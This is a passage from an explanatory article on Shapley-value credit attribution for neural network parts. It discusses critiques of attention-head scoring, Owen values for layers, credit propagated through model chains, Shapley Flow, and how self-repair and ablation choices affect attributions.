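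*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines the worth of a set of heads as the joint entropy of their outputs, which measures how much they vary over 500 mathematics problems. A head's score is its own entropy plus half of a term for each pair it belongs to. Under the usual dividend formula, this term is the pair's joint entropy minus the sum of the two heads' entropies, which is never positive. The paper reverses the sign, so heads gain credit for duplicating one another when they should lose it.

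The sample size also affects the pair terms. For the language model BERT, almost all of them are 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads get this value if each head's output is different for every one of the 500 problems, even if the heads are unrelated. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the redundancy that Bouchaffra infers from them.

When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the heads in GPT-2, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Random removal raised it to about 38. Random removal was sometimes better when Bouchaffra removed no more than about 12 percent of the heads.

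*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a different game. Its SHAP values explain a separate classifier that takes measurements of the heads as inputs, so they show which heads the classifier relies on. These can include heads that are a useful sign of a correct answer but did not help to produce it.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by intervening inside a single attention head. The players are the head's three inputs. The query and key determine which words the head attends to, and the value determines what it passes on. Each input comes either from the original prompt or from a contrasting one. There are only eight combinations, so the Shapley values have a simple closed form. They sum to the head's importance when all three inputs come from the original prompt, minus its importance when all three come from the contrasting one.

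### Layers as groups

Most networks already have a hierarchy, since heads belong to layers. Suppose layer A contains heads A1 and A2, a later layer contains only head B, and the network gives the right answer if B and at least one of A1 and A2 are working. This is the glove game again, with B as the left-hand glove. The Owen value, which divides worth among groups before dividing it within them, gives a different result from the Shapley value:

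| Rule | A1 | A2 | B | Total for layer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, no groups | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value, heads grouped by layer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without groups, B arrives first in a third of the orders and completes a working set in all the others. If layer A had a third spare head, B would arrive first in only a quarter of the orders, and layer A's total would fall to 1/4. Under the Owen value, the layers would still get 1/2 each.

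Both calculations use the same network, but they divide the credit differently because one treats heads as the players and the other treats layers as the players. The network's behaviour does not determine which to use, so one cannot conclude from the calculations either that the later layer matters twice as much as layer A or that the two matter equally.

The grouping also records only which layer contains each head, not that early layers supply the input to later ones. If an analyst instead requires early heads to arrive first, B always completes the working set and gets the full credit of 1. If late heads must arrive first, B gets 0 and the two heads in layer A get 1/2 each.

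Causal influence often does not form a tree. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that is part of the input to all later layers. A layer can therefore affect the output by many routes, including some that bypass the next layer. A tree of layers and heads shows how the parts nest, so the levels value on that tree should not be taken to show which parts influence which.

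### Passing credit back through a series of models

Causal order is easier to follow when separate models form a chain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, give the example of a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score along with the bank's own data. Other companies compute the two scores with models they keep secret. An explanation of the bank's model can show that the credit score mattered, but not why it was low.

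The method starts at the end of the chain and works backwards. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 20 points above the baseline, and this adds 6 to the output of the bank's model. If the credit company attributes 15 of the 20 points to payment history and 5 to low debt, then payment history receives 15 × 6/20 = 4.5 and low debt receives 5 × 6/20 = 1.5. The company can calculate these two numbers itself and return them without revealing its model, as long as everyone uses the same baselines.

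Chen and his co-authors prove that the credits at every stage sum to the same total, the final output minus the baseline output. The 6 for the credit score and the 4.5 and 1.5 for its inputs are therefore the same credit at two stages, so adding all three numbers would count it twice.

Dividing credit stage by stage need not give the Shapley values of the whole chain. Suppose the credit score is x₁ − x₂, and the bank's model outputs the score if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both features are 0 in the baseline and 1 for the applicant. The score is 0 in both cases, so it receives no credit, and neither do the features. But if x₁ is raised first, the output rises to 1, and raising x₂ then brings it back to 0. If x₂ is raised first, the output stays at 0 throughout. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂.

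Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to satisfy all the axioms. They recommend it mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting what to investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer exact axiomatic methods or simpler models where these are feasible.

The researchers tested the method on loan data with 22 features, divided among simulated fraud, credit and bank models. The fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs to the bank's model. Passing the credit for these scores back to the original features identified the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last missed payment as important. When they removed the five most important features, the results were similar to those of the best methods that need access to all three models, and this method ran several orders of magnitude faster.

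### Credit for connections

Shapley Flow, which Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2021, credits the connections between parts instead of the parts. They designed it for causal graphs of a model's input features, but the idea applies to other graphs without cycles. It activates one route from the input to the output at a time and credits every connection on the route with the resulting change in the output. It then averages each connection's credit over the orders that finish one route before returning to the last fork to take another.

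In the earlier example, suppose A1 and A2 both receive the input and send their results to B, which produces the output. Whichever route is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. The connections from A1 and A2 to B therefore get 1/2 each, and the connection from B to the output gets 1. The credits in each layer sum to 1, so the two layers no longer divide a total of 1 between them.

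The credit that enters a part of the graph equals the credit that leaves it. The credits of the connections that cross any line separating the input from the output sum to the total change in the output.

Crediting connections also separates the routes by which a part affects the output. Suppose an early head A affects the output both directly and through a later head B. The direct route alone raises the output by 2, the route through B alone by 6, and both together by 10. Shapley Flow gives the direct connection (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and each connection on the route through B (6 + 8)/2 = 7.

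With heads A and B as the players, A alone is worth 2, B alone is worth 0 because it receives nothing from A, and both together are worth 10. Their Shapley values are 6 and 4. A's 6 is the sum of its direct effect, 2, and half of the additional 8 that the two heads produce together, so a reader cannot tell from this total that most of A's influence passes through B.

A network's design specifies its connections, whereas a causal graph of input features usually rests on assumptions. But to credit those connections, the analyst still has to choose an inactive state to represent the removal of each part, and later parts may behave differently when an earlier one is in that state.

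### When later parts compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without randomly switching off parts, so such training cannot be the only cause.

When a head is removed, other parts of the model can make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures it by comparing a head's direct effect on the output with the change after its removal. If a head directly adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers that score by only 1, the other parts have made up for 2. The paper found that fine-tuning a model on a task changed the amount of self-repair for one head, so a head's marginal contribution can depend on how the rest of the network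 has adapted to the task.

Self-repair does not violate the Shapley axioms, because v(S) is still a definite number for every set S. But that number describes how the remaining parts behave after the others are removed, which may differ from how they behave in the intact network. Suppose head A normally produces the answer, and head B contributes only if A is off. Either head alone is worth 1, and both together are also worth 1, so each gets 1/2. Head B receives half the credit even though it contributes nothing in normal use. This split is reasonable as a measure of what the network could do with some of its parts, but misleading as an account of which parts produced this answer.

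A model may appear to repair itself after a part is removed even if no backup switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later parts constantly oppose the signal from an earlier one, so removing the earlier part also removes the opposition.

The researchers studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how the contributions of later parts changed. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at intermediate steps fairly well, as one would expect from a fixed connection rather than a backup that switches on at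 some threshold. They also tested GPT-2 on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Both tasks have one-word answers, so self-repair could work differently when a model writes longer texts.

A negative interaction does not show that one part is a backup for another, because it can also arise when one part opposes another. The credits would differ between the two cases. Suppose an early part alone adds 10, and a later part that opposes it reduces this to 8 but does nothing on its own. The early part gets 9 and the later part gets −1, with an interaction of −2. In the backup game, each head gets 1/2 and the interaction is −1.

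Ahmad and his co-authors also show that standard ways of removing a part have different effects. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 puts it below the activation for the false statement, which reverses the signal and exaggerates it.

Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset does not always solve the problem. If another pair of statements has activations of 7 for "true" and 5 for "false", and the average is 5, the replacement turns the signal for "true" into the signal for "false". A worth function that averages over many prompts can therefore mix removals of very different strength, even if the analyst applies the same rule each time.

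In some networks, later layers correct earlier ones even when nothing is missing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern. In one model, it was not visible after 5 percent of training but had begun to appear by 21 percent, so the network learns it.

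When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added a contribution in the same direction as the missing one. They caution that such extreme changes put the network in states that do not occur in normal use, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections.

These corrections also affect attempts to credit learned features. Researchers often express a layer's output as a sum of a few directions and try to interpret each one as a feature. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that some of these features are only candidates that the next layer removes. If so, a feature can be prominent in one layer but contribute little to the final answer.

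Removing a part of a model can also have an effect simply because it is a large disturbance, and an analyst could mistake that effect for evidence about the particular part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in a vision model by comparing the removal of a block of the network with disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the block, not on the size of the disturbance.

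Training can make removing filters less disruptive. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second version of their gender classifier with each filter switched off at random half of the time. Its accuracy was 95 percent instead of 98, and its filters' Shapley values were closer to 0. Removing almost half of the filters, starting with the least valuable, now had little effect, but switching off the 30 most valuable still ruined the network's performance.

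### From a part's effect to its function

A sound attribution supports a precise but limited claim. For one filter in Inception-v3, the claim would be that adding the filter raises accuracy on a given set of images by a certain amount on average, when filters are added in random order and those not yet added are replaced by their average output. Changing the replacement values, the images, the measure or the grouping can change the attribution without making the original claim false.

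Whether credits reveal a fault can depend on the quantity they divide. In one experiment, Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The credits for the model's predictions kept much the same overall pattern, but the credits for its prediction error showed that the incorrect body weights had caused many mistakes for people who had died.

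Even a correct Shapley value does not show what a part computes or represents. Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find two filters that were critical for recognising dumbbells, but had to look at the images that activated each filter most to learn what it responded to. One responded to dumbbell shapes and the other to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

A part's apparent meaning doesn't reliably predict its effect either. Ahmad and his co-authors selected parts whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, but in the intact models, some of these parts had no effect on the verdict and others worked against it.

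The link between a part and its inputs is clearer if the designers build it into the network. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) presents a network in which each internal unit depends on a known set of inputs and outputs 0 if any of them is missing. The final output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so each unit's weighted output is part of the dividend of its set. Dividing each weighted output equally among the inputs in its set, then adding up each input's shares, gives the exact Shapley values of the inputs from a single run of the network. An analyst knows which combination of inputs each unit requires, but still has to work out what that combination means.
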